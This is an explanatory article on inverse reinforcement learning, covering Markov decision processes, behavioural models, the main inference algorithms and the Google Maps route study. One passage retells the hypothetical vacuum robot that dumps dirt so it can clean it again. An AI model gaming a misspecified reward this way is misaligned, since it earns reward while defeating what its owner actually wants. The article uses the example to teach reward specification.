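# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring reward functions from behaviour, and the assumption that they stay the same

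## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why infer a reward instead of writing one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring the goals of an agent, such as a taxi driver, an animal or another machine, from its behaviour. An IRL algorithm takes a record of that behaviour and returns a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function instead, and the algorithm finds behaviour that earns a high total reward, usually by trial and error.

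Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL is close to what economists call revealed preference, inferring what people want from what they choose. Biologists have used IRL to understand animal behaviour. Engineers use it when they can show a machine a task but cannot write a formula for doing it well. Some researchers also hope that machines could learn human values this way, which is a much more demanding use of the method.

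### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

Both kinds of learning use the same model of acting over time, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. Transition probabilities $\tau$ give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action, and a starting distribution $\mu_0$ gives the chance of starting in each state. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29.

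A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards, and its discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The value of a state under a policy is the expected total for an agent that starts there and follows that policy. Much of the IRL literature works with a close relative, the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$: the expected total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible ever after. Exactly one function satisfies the recursion

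$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher $Q^*$, and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions.

In Skalse and Abate's statement of the inverse reinforcement learning problem, an observer sees a policy that an unknown reward function $R$ produced, given particular transition probabilities, a starting distribution and a discount factor. The observer has to find a reward function as similar to $R$ as possible, in whatever sense of "similar" matters for the intended use. The observer normally knows the states and actions, but may not know the transition probabilities or the discount factor. In practice, the observer sees only trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation) went through, rather than a whole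 policy. Usually more than one reward function fits these trajectories. The standard set-up assumes that the demonstrator has a single reward function that never changes.

### Hand-written rewards

There is no need to infer a reward for chess, because one is easy to write. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and with that reward, programs that play against themselves have overtaken the best human players. Rewards for household work are harder to write. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, which come from earlier work on learning from human preferences. Anyone can recognise when these tasks are done well, but it is far from obvious what number to give each movement of the arm.

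A reward formula can also look right and be badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a case that Russell and Norvig described in 2010, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the action of cleaning up dirt. The optimal policy is to clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again, endlessly. Suppose the room holds one load of dirt and each collection earns a reward of 1. A robot that collects the load and stops earns 1. A robot that dumps the load and collects it again every second step earns $1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about 5.3 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot has correctly maximised the reward it was given, but that reward counts acts of cleaning, when the owner wanted a clean floor.

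Rewarding a clean floor closes that loophole, but the designer must then specify how much cleanliness counts relative to, say, noise in the evening. Driving involves many such trade-offs. A driver weighs speed against the gap to the car in front, and a smooth ride against getting past a slow lorry. Most drivers do this competently but could not say how many seconds of delay are worth one more metre of gap. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task where these trade-offs are hard to write down, and proposes learning from an expert's demonstrations instead.

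Their remedy was a parametric reward: a reward function of a chosen form, with parameters that an algorithm fits to behaviour. The simplest form is a weighted sum,

$$R_w(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots + w_K f_K(s,a),$$

where each feature $f_k$ measures something that might matter, such as travel time or road surface, and each weight $w_k$ sets how much it matters. The designer still has to think of the features. What the designer no longer has to supply is the weights, the part that people find so hard to state. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, the fitting step is a search for the parameters that best explain the expert's behaviour.

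The chosen features can also leave out something that matters. If the vacuum robot's only feature is the amount of dirt collected, no choice of weight can make the reward depend on the state of the floor. A neural network loosens this restriction because it can form its own features from raw descriptions of the state, but its thousands or millions of parameters are much harder to interpret than a short list of weights.

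In route planning, a learned reward has matched travellers' choices more often than a hand-designed one. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) modelled the world's road network as an MDP with 200 million states, in which states are road segments and actions are turns. They measured how often the best route under each reward function was exactly the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, a reward based on predicted travel time alone matched 38.9 percent of trips. Adding hand-designed penalties raised this to 42.8 percent, and the learned reward, which combined a neural network with a sparse linear part, reached 49.6 percent. For two-wheelers in a smaller set of cities, the hand-designed penalties did slightly worse than travel time alone (44.8 against 45.1 percent), while the learned reward reached 55.6 percent.

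Learning the reward did not always improve results, however. An older IRL method with a plain weighted sum matched 42.4 percent of car trips in those cities, compared with 42.7 percent for the hand-designed penalties. Results also depended on the form of the reward. With the paper's own algorithm, a weighted sum matched 45.5 percent, a neural network 46.3 percent and the combined form 50.3 percent. All the trips came from people with navigation switched on, so some of the routes may reflect the app's advice as much as the traveller's preferences. A match with behaviour is also only indirect evidence that a traveller would prefer the route on reflection.

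### Origins

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem in the form that machine learning took up. People and animals have no visible reward function, so a scientist who wants to model them as reward seekers has to infer one. A machine that learns a task from demonstrations may also do better if it first learns what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms, both for an observer who knows the whole policy and for the more realistic case of an observer who has a finite set of trajectories.

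Researchers in other fields had already studied the problem under different names. Barnes and colleagues trace it to Rudolf Kálmán, who in 1964 asked which objective a given controller would be optimal for; control theorists call this inverse optimal control. Economists studied it through dynamic discrete choice, which concerns people who choose repeatedly from a short list of options while looking ahead. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In Rust's model, the reward for an action has a part that the economist can describe and a random part, a "shock", that only the person sees. The person always picks the best option, but the choices look random to the economist, who cannot see the shocks. The economist can still learn about the describable part of the reward from how often the person chooses each option.

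Economists inferred rewards mainly to predict the effects of policies that no one had tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly how buyers would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and computed what the same consumers would do under different taxes. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions.

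### Why not copy the behaviour?

The obvious alternative to IRL is to copy the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning does this by training a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the observed state. It takes little compute and needs no theory of why the demonstrator acted, but small errors compound. One wrong action can take the model into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow, and its total shortfall relative to the demonstrator can grow with the square of the task's length.

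A policy for driving to work lists turns on a particular map, so part of it becomes useless if the council closes a bridge. A reward function that penalises travel time and favours quiet roads still applies, and a planner can use it to compute a new route. Ng and Russell called the reward "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy. For example, on a map with 1,000 road segments and three turns at each, one table of 3,000 rewards serves every destination with a small fixed change at the end point, whereas a policy table needs a separate entry for each combination of segment, turn and destination, or 3 million in all. Barnes and colleagues relied on this when they computed the learned rewards once, stored them, and used an ordinary route-search algorithm for each new request.

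Rawat and Rust also describe experimental support from a test that Fu, Luo and Levine ran in 2018 with a simulated four-legged "ant". After training, the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A policy from an imitation method failed completely, but the ant learned a new crawling gait when it was retrained with a reward function that a form of IRL had recovered from demonstrations.

However, the proof behind that method covers only deterministic environments and rewards that depend on the state alone. Skalse and Abate show more generally that, under the standard assumptions, a learned reward is safe to use in the environment where it was learned, but nobody can guarantee that it will carry over to a new one. A reward fitted to city traffic may reflect facts about the city as well as the driver's preferences. A reward can transfer where a copied policy cannot, but whether it does depends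 on how well the data separate the driver's preferences from facts about the environment.

How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its purpose. A false reward is good enough for imitation if it produces good behaviour, but learning what a person wants requires a reward that is right about the person. Even then, a machine should not simply adopt that reward as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that could correctly infer from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee. The robot's objective should be for the person to get what they want, not to get coffee for itself.

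### Three models of how people act

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm must assume something about how the reward produces the behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model, and find that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The oldest is optimality. The demonstrator gives positive probability only to actions with the highest value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

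This leaves no room for slips, and people slip. The second model, Boltzmann rationality, replaces the strict maximum with a tendency:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

The demonstrator can choose any action but is more likely to choose better ones. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how much more likely. When $\beta$ is near zero, the demonstrator chooses almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the behaviour approaches optimality.

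Maximum causal entropy, the third model, puts the randomness into the objective. The demonstrator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right],$$

where $H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy of the policy in a state, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that spread. The solution again has an exponential form, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q^S(s,a)/\alpha)$, but with a "soft" action value in place of $Q^*$:

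$$Q^S(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right].$$

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes now but values each action as though every later choice will be perfect, whereas the maximum causal entropy model allows for randomness in later choices when valuing an action. Skalse and Abate use a train journey to illustrate why the second model might suit people. Given a direct train and a slightly faster journey with several changes, a perfect planner takes the faster journey, but someone who knows that a missed connection is likely may sensibly take the direct train. Rust's economic model leads to the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy when the hidden shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, although the economist attributes the randomness to missing information rather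 than to a taste for variety.

A small example shows the models at work. A commuter can drive to the office by a scenic route or a fast one, and over 100 mornings takes the scenic route 73 times. Today's route does not affect tomorrow's options, so everything after the trip cancels out and only the rewards of the two routes matter. Under strict optimality, a person who mixes the two must value them exactly equally, and the 73 to 27 split carries no information. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the difference in reward, so

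$$R(\text{scenic}) - R(\text{fast}) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

Maximum causal entropy with $\alpha = 1$ gives the same answer, because there are no later choices over which the two models could differ. A hundred mornings give only a rough estimate. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44, and even that assumes that the choices were independent and that the commuter's reward function stayed the same throughout.

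## How do algorithms turn behaviour into a reward function?

We could work out the commuter's reward with a single logarithm because today's route had no effect on tomorrow's options. On a longer journey, each turn determines which turns are possible next, and a driver may take a slow road now to reach a fast one later, so an algorithm has to consider whole plans. Most IRL methods repeatedly try a reward function, compute the behaviour it would produce, compare that with the demonstrator's behaviour, and adjust the reward function. The methods differ in what they compare and in how they choose between reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well.

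### Ng and Russell's linear program

The methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. In the simplest case, the observer knows the whole policy and all the transition probabilities, and the reward depends only on the state. Number the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is $a_1$. The matrix $P_{a_1}$ holds the transition probabilities under those choices, and $P_a$ holds the ones under some other action $a$. The values of the states form a vector $V$ with $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so

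$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the test for optimality from this. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if no other action leads to better next states on average. The reward for the present state is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives

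$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

$R$ is the only unknown in this inequality, and it appears linearly. Standard software can therefore search the reward functions that satisfy the inequality, even with thousands of states.

Suppose a cat can be on a chair or a windowsill. At each step it can stay or move, and it always goes to the windowsill and stays there. The value of the windowsill is $R_{\text{sill}}/(1-\gamma)$, and the value of the chair is $R_{\text{chair}} + \gamma R_{\text{sill}}/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is $R_{\text{sill}} - R_{\text{chair}}$, so both inequalities reduce to $R_{\text{sill}} \ge R_{\text{chair}}$. The cat's behaviour implies nothing more about the rewards, and even a reward of zero in both places satisfies this condition.

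Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for picking one reward out of the many that pass. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes its two aims: the demonstrator's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small and mostly zero. As a linear program, the rule is to maximise

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \left[(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s))(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\right] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

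where $P_a(s)$ is the row of the matrix for state $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large rewards. The program also needs a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of each reward, since otherwise it could double the margin by doubling every number. For the cat, with a limit of 1 and a small penalty, the answer is $+1$ for the windowsill and $-1$ for the chair. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the answer is zero for both. The behaviour fixed the order of the two places, but the limit and the penalty fixed the numbers.

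When the observer has only some trajectories, Ng and Russell's algorithm represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and keeps a growing list of policies, starting with a random one. It finds weights under which the demonstrator's trajectories receive more reward than every policy on the list, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this version as an important first step but neither practical nor efficient. It also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. A person who takes one wrong turn violates an inequality that the reward must satisfy, and there may then be no reward that satisfies them all except a trivial one.

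### Matching feature expectations

A student can learn to drive as well as the instructor without knowing how the instructor weighs comfort against speed. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this observation, looking for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under the right reward, whatever that is, without trying to find the reward itself.

They assumed that the true reward has the weighted-sum form, $R(s) = w \cdot f(s)$. For any policy, the feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

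$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t f(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

Because the reward is linear, the weights come outside the sum, and the expected total reward of a policy is $w \cdot F(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same total, whatever the weights are. An approximate match is nearly as good. If the absolute weights sum to at most 1, and the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $F_E$, then

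$$|w \cdot F(\pi) - w \cdot F_E| \le \|w\|\,\|F(\pi) - F_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

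The search in step 2 is the same problem a support vector machine solves, which is to find the plane that separates two sets of points with the widest gap. When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on its list matches the demonstrator to within $\varepsilon$. The learner follows the mixture by picking one policy at random at the start of each run and keeping to it.

For the commuter, let the single feature be 1 for the scenic route and 0 for the fast one, so the commuter's feature expectation is 0.73. If the algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the fast route, whose feature expectation is 0, the best separating weight is 1, with a margin of 0.73. The best policy for that weight always takes the scenic route, so its feature expectation is 1. No weight now makes the commuter score higher than both policies, because always taking the scenic route scores highest under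 a positive weight and never taking it scores highest under a negative one. The margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops. A 73 to 27 mixture of the scenic and fast policies matches the commuter exactly, but the final weight is 0, so the method reproduces the behaviour without learning how much the commuter likes the scenery.

Abbeel and Ng were clear that their guarantee concerns performance and not the recovered weights. They proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features $K$, and that

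$$m \ge \frac{2K}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1 - \delta$. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 on totals that cannot exceed 10, and 95 percent confidence, that comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. The experiments needed far fewer. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where moves failed 30 percent of the time, the method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more. The features in that test could represent the true reward exactly, which favoured the method.

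In a second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car along a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful to deliberately destructive. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds using 15 features for the lane and the distance to the nearest car, and the researchers then picked one of the resulting policies by eye. The chosen policy drove much like the demonstration in every case. The weight on collisions was $-0.077$ for the careful style and $+0.234$ for the style that aimed to hit other cars. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not score the results. Their theory also does not guarantee that the weights will look this sensible.

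Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich refined the margin idea in 2006 with maximum margin planning, which requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstration. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues objected to margin methods in general. These methods require the demonstration to score higher than every alternative by some margin under one reward function, even though real demonstrations contain mistakes and reflect things that no feature measures.

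### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir dealt with slips in 2007 by treating them as a matter of probability. Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour. It then asks how probable the demonstrator's actions would be under each reward function, using the Boltzmann-rational model. The posterior, the updated distribution, is

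$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_{i} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_{a}\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s_i,a))}.$$

With a posterior over reward functions, a wrong turn makes a reward function less probable but does not rule it out. The posterior also includes all the reward functions that fit, weighted by how well they explain the data, so the algorithm does not have to choose one.

Computing the posterior directly is infeasible for a problem of any real size because it requires summing over every possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir instead drew samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm holds one candidate reward, proposes a small random change, solves the MDP for the changed reward and compares the two posterior probabilities. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, but accepts one that lowers it only some of the time, and less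 often the bigger the drop. Over a long run, the candidates it visits appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

Suppose an observer has seen the commuter on only ten mornings, seven of them on the scenic route, and starts with a bell-shaped prior for the weight, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate from the data alone is 0.85. The posterior peaks at 0.58, with a probability of about 14 percent that the commuter prefers the fast route. After 100 mornings with 73 scenic trips, the posterior peaks at 0.95, close to the 0.99 estimated from the data alone, and the probability that the commuter prefers the fast route is negligible. A machine can use the spread of the posterior to decide whether it has seen enough, or in which situations to ask for another demonstration.

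When data are scarce, the choice of prior strongly affects the inferred reward. Methods without an explicit prior still rely on an implicit one. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states.

The behavioural model in this form of Bayesian IRL has another weakness. Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left on to a road with no further choices, or right on to a road that soon splits in two, and all three paths earn the same total reward. The best plan after each turn is equally good, so the Boltzmann-rational model gives each turn a probability of 50 percent. The left-hand path then gets 50 percent, and the two right-hand paths get 25 percent each. Rawat and Rust use the term label bias for this effect, in which a path becomes more probable merely because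 it passes fewer junctions. If drivers used all three paths equally often, an algorithm based on this model would infer that they dislike the left-hand road, when they may be indifferent.

### Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues removed this bias in 2008, in work that they applied to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They gave probabilities to whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ depends only on its total reward:

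$$P_w(\xi) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\xi))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp(w \cdot f(\xi')),$$

where $f(\xi)$ is the vector of feature totals along the trajectory. The three equal paths now get a third each. Equal treatment is not always more realistic. If the right-hand paths differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a driver may think of them as one option, and the old 50 percent would be nearer the mark.

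To fit the weights, the algorithm makes the observed trajectories as probable as it can. With $N$ demonstrations and $\bar f$ for their average feature totals, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_w(\xi_i) = w \cdot \bar f - \log Z(w).$$

The gradient is the direction in which the weights should change to raise this number fastest. The first term contributes $\bar f$. Differentiating the second gives

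$$\nabla \log Z(w) = \frac{\sum_{\xi} f(\xi)\exp(w\cdot f(\xi))}{Z(w)} = \sum_{\xi} P_w(\xi) f(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_w[f],$$

which is the average feature totals that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore the observed feature count minus the expected one:

$$\nabla L(w) = \bar f - \mathbb{E}_w[f].$$

If drivers use quiet roads more than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on quiet roads. It stops when the predicted and observed counts agree.

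For the commuter, the observed count is 0.73. With a weight of 0, the model gives each route 50 percent, so the gradient is $0.73 - 0.50 = 0.23$. A step of size 1 moves the weight to 0.23 and the prediction for the scenic route to about 56 percent. The gradient is now 0.17, and the next step moves the weight to 0.40 and the prediction to 60 percent. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches the observed count. The weight is 0.90 after ten steps and 0.98 after twenty, and it settles at $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. This algorithm attributes the mixed behaviour to a preference of a definite strength, whereas Abbeel and Ng's ended with a weight of 0 and a coin toss. The inference depends on the assumption that people act more often on stronger preferences.

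The name "maximum entropy" comes from another derivation. Many policies may match the demonstrator's feature counts, as Abbeel and Ng's mixtures do. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, arguing that it assumes the least beyond what the data require. Solving that problem with Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for maximising under constraints, gives the same exponential formula, and the multipliers are the reward weights. With a linear reward, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so an algorithm that climbs in small steps cannot get stuck on a lower one.

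The environment is rarely deterministic, and the 2008 formula predicts behaviour badly when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the motorway is clear on half of all mornings, for a total reward of 2, and jammed on the other half, for a total of $-2$, while the side roads always give 0. Both routes average 0. But the formula weights each outcome by the exponential of its reward, which gives the motorway an average weight of $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2 \approx 3.8$ against 1 for the side roads, so it predicts that 79 percent of drivers will take the motorway. It in effect treats the traffic as something drivers can choose. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced it with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices, not in the traffic, and predicts 50 percent. The gradient keeps its form, with discounted feature counts when there is a discount factor.

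A real road network has too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm uses two passes instead. The backward pass starts from the destination and computes the soft action values, which give the policy. The forward pass follows that policy from the starting point and adds up how often it reaches each state. Those frequencies give the expected feature counts. Each gradient step requires both passes, and both require the transition probabilities.

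The sum over trajectories can also be infinite. If every junction offers two ways on and every road segment has the same negative reward, each extra segment doubles the number of possible paths and multiplies the weight of each path by the exponential of the segment's reward. The total is finite only if the reward per segment is below $-\ln 2$, about −0.69. With rewards closer to zero, long detours are so numerous that together they outweigh the direct routes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* proves the general condition for road networks and reports sudden jumps in the training error when rewards came close to zero.

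In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Most IRL methods that use neural networks build on it.

### Neural rewards

When a neural network $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ takes the place of the weighted sum, the gradient changes only slightly:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{s,a}\left(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\theta(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a).$$

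Here $\rho_E(s,a)$ is how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho_\theta(s,a)$ is how often the model does. Training raises the reward for state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits more often than the model, and lowers it for those the model visits more often. But the objective no longer has a single peak, so two runs from different starting points can end with different rewards.

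The greater difficulty is the amount of computation. Changing the reward can change the best policy, so the algorithm alternates between an outer loop that adjusts the reward and an inner loop that solves a full reinforcement learning problem. Rawat and Rust estimate that one step of policy iteration, a standard way of solving an MDP, takes around $n^3$ operations for $n$ states, unless the problem has a special structure. For 1,000 states that is a billion operations, and the inner loop may need several such steps for each adjustment. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the algorithm can't work through them one by one.

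Finn, Levine and Abbeel addressed this problem in 2016 with guided cost learning. Their inner loop improves the policy for only a few steps before the reward changes again. The trajectories therefore come from a half-trained policy rather than the model's own distribution, and the algorithm corrects for the difference by importance sampling. If the half-trained policy takes the scenic route half the time but the model gives that route a probability of 73 percent under the current reward, each scenic trajectory counts $0.73/0.5 = 1.46$ times and each fast one $0.27/0.5 = 0.54$ times. The correction works badly if the policy rarely produces trajectories that are likely under the current reward, because the few it does produce then carry very large weights.

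Adversarial methods replace the comparison of feature counts with a contest between two networks. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, also from 2016, trains a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, while reinforcement learning trains the learner to fool it. Neither network needs the transition probabilities, only samples. But the discriminator's best guess for a pair is

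$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ measure how often the demonstrator and the learner visit it. How often anyone visits a place depends on the environment as well as on what they want, so the output is a poor guide in a new environment. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the output is also one half everywhere and carries no information about preferences.

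Fu, Luo and Levine changed the form of the discriminator in 2018 so that a reward could survive the contest. In adversarial IRL it is

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp(g(s,a,s'))}{\exp(g(s,a,s')) + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad g(s,a,s') = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

One network, $r_\theta$, represents the reward. The other, $h$, is meant to absorb whatever comes from a state's prospects rather than from the reward itself. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator outputs one half, which requires $\exp(g) = \pi(a \mid s)$. For the commuter, $g$ is then $\ln 0.73 \approx -0.31$ for the scenic route and $\ln 0.27 \approx -1.31$ for the fast one. The difference is 1, the same preference that the gradient method found. This is the method behind the four-legged ant that learned to crawl. The proof that $r_\theta$ separates cleanly from $h$ holds only under the narrow conditions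 already described.

Economists have long had a way to avoid most of the inner loop. In 1993, Hotz and Miller estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data by counting how often people chose each option in each state. If the reward is linear in known features, those probabilities are enough to compute the discounted feature totals once, before the search for weights. However, errors in the counts carry over into the weights, and the counts are unreliable for states that few people visited. Rawat and Rust describe several recent methods that build on this idea, using neural networks and needing no model of the transitions. One of them, GLADIUS (2025), fits one network to the action values and another to the expected value of the next state, then obtains the reward by subtraction. It provably converges to the right answer if both networks can represent the true functions and the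 reward of one action in each state is already known.

### What features and networks leave out

No algorithm, even one that uses a neural network, can recover a preference that depends on something missing from the data. Suppose the commuter was late on 20 of the 100 mornings, and took the scenic route on 3 of those and 70 of the other 80, for the same total of 73. If lateness is a feature, the algorithm gives the scenic route a weight of about $+1.9$ on ordinary mornings and $-1.7$ on late ones. Without that feature, it returns a weight of 1, which describes neither kind of morning. It would then mispredict a week in which roadworks make the commuter late every day.

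A feature's weight can also include the value of something omitted from the features that tends to occur with it. If the scenic route passes a good bakery, the weight on scenery includes the value of the bread, and it will be wrong on a scenic road without a bakery. Abbeel and Ng proved that a small omission does limited damage to imitation. If the features can match the true reward to within some error in every state, the learner's shortfall in performance is at most proportional to that error. This bound applies only to performance in the environment of the demonstrations and doesn't guarantee that the weights are accurate.

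### The Google Maps study

The largest test of these methods on real behaviour used Google's road network, and as of August 2026 Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application. The test used two weeks of trips, excluding those with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. The researchers split the trips by date, with about 110 million for training and 10 million for evaluation. An average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

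Barnes and colleagues trained a reward function with 360 million parameters. A neural network with 144,000 parameters scored each link in the road network from features such as travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Nearly all the other parameters were corrections, one for each link, and a penalty on nonzero corrections kept most of them at zero. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each, starting from the hand-designed penalties. The final training run took 1.4 years of graphics-chip time, spread over a large cluster.

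Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, combines the older methods. For the first $H$ steps from any point on the observed route, it uses the maximum entropy model, which accounts for every possible onward route. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver takes the best route, which ordinary route-search software can find with little computation. With $H = 0$ it becomes maximum margin planning, with $H = 1$ it uses the behavioural model of Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on $H$ it is maximum entropy IRL. The best setting was $H = 10$, which was slightly more accurate than maximum entropy and trained 70 percent faster. They suggest that people may plan this way, comparing many options nearby and relying on approximations further off, but they did not test that explanation separately.

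The main result, a 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality, is the relative increase in exact matches over the hand-designed penalties. For cars worldwide, a gain of 7 percentage points is a relative increase of 16 percent. An exact match is a strict standard, since one different turn in 100 segments counts as a failure. The overlap between the predicted and actual routes rose less for cars worldwide, from 69 to 72 percent.

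The results for car trips in the nine cities show where the improvement came from. Each figure is the percentage of exact matches.

| Algorithm | Weighted sum | Neural network | One parameter per link | Network plus link parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian (most probable reward only) | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
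| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The three probabilistic algorithms were within a percentage point of one another in every column. The new algorithm led the next best by 0.23 points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers, but neither difference was significant at the usual 5 percent level (p-values of 0.051 and 0.122). The form of the reward mattered much more than the choice among these algorithms. Replacing the weighted sum with a network added at most a point, while giving each link its own parameter added about four points or more.

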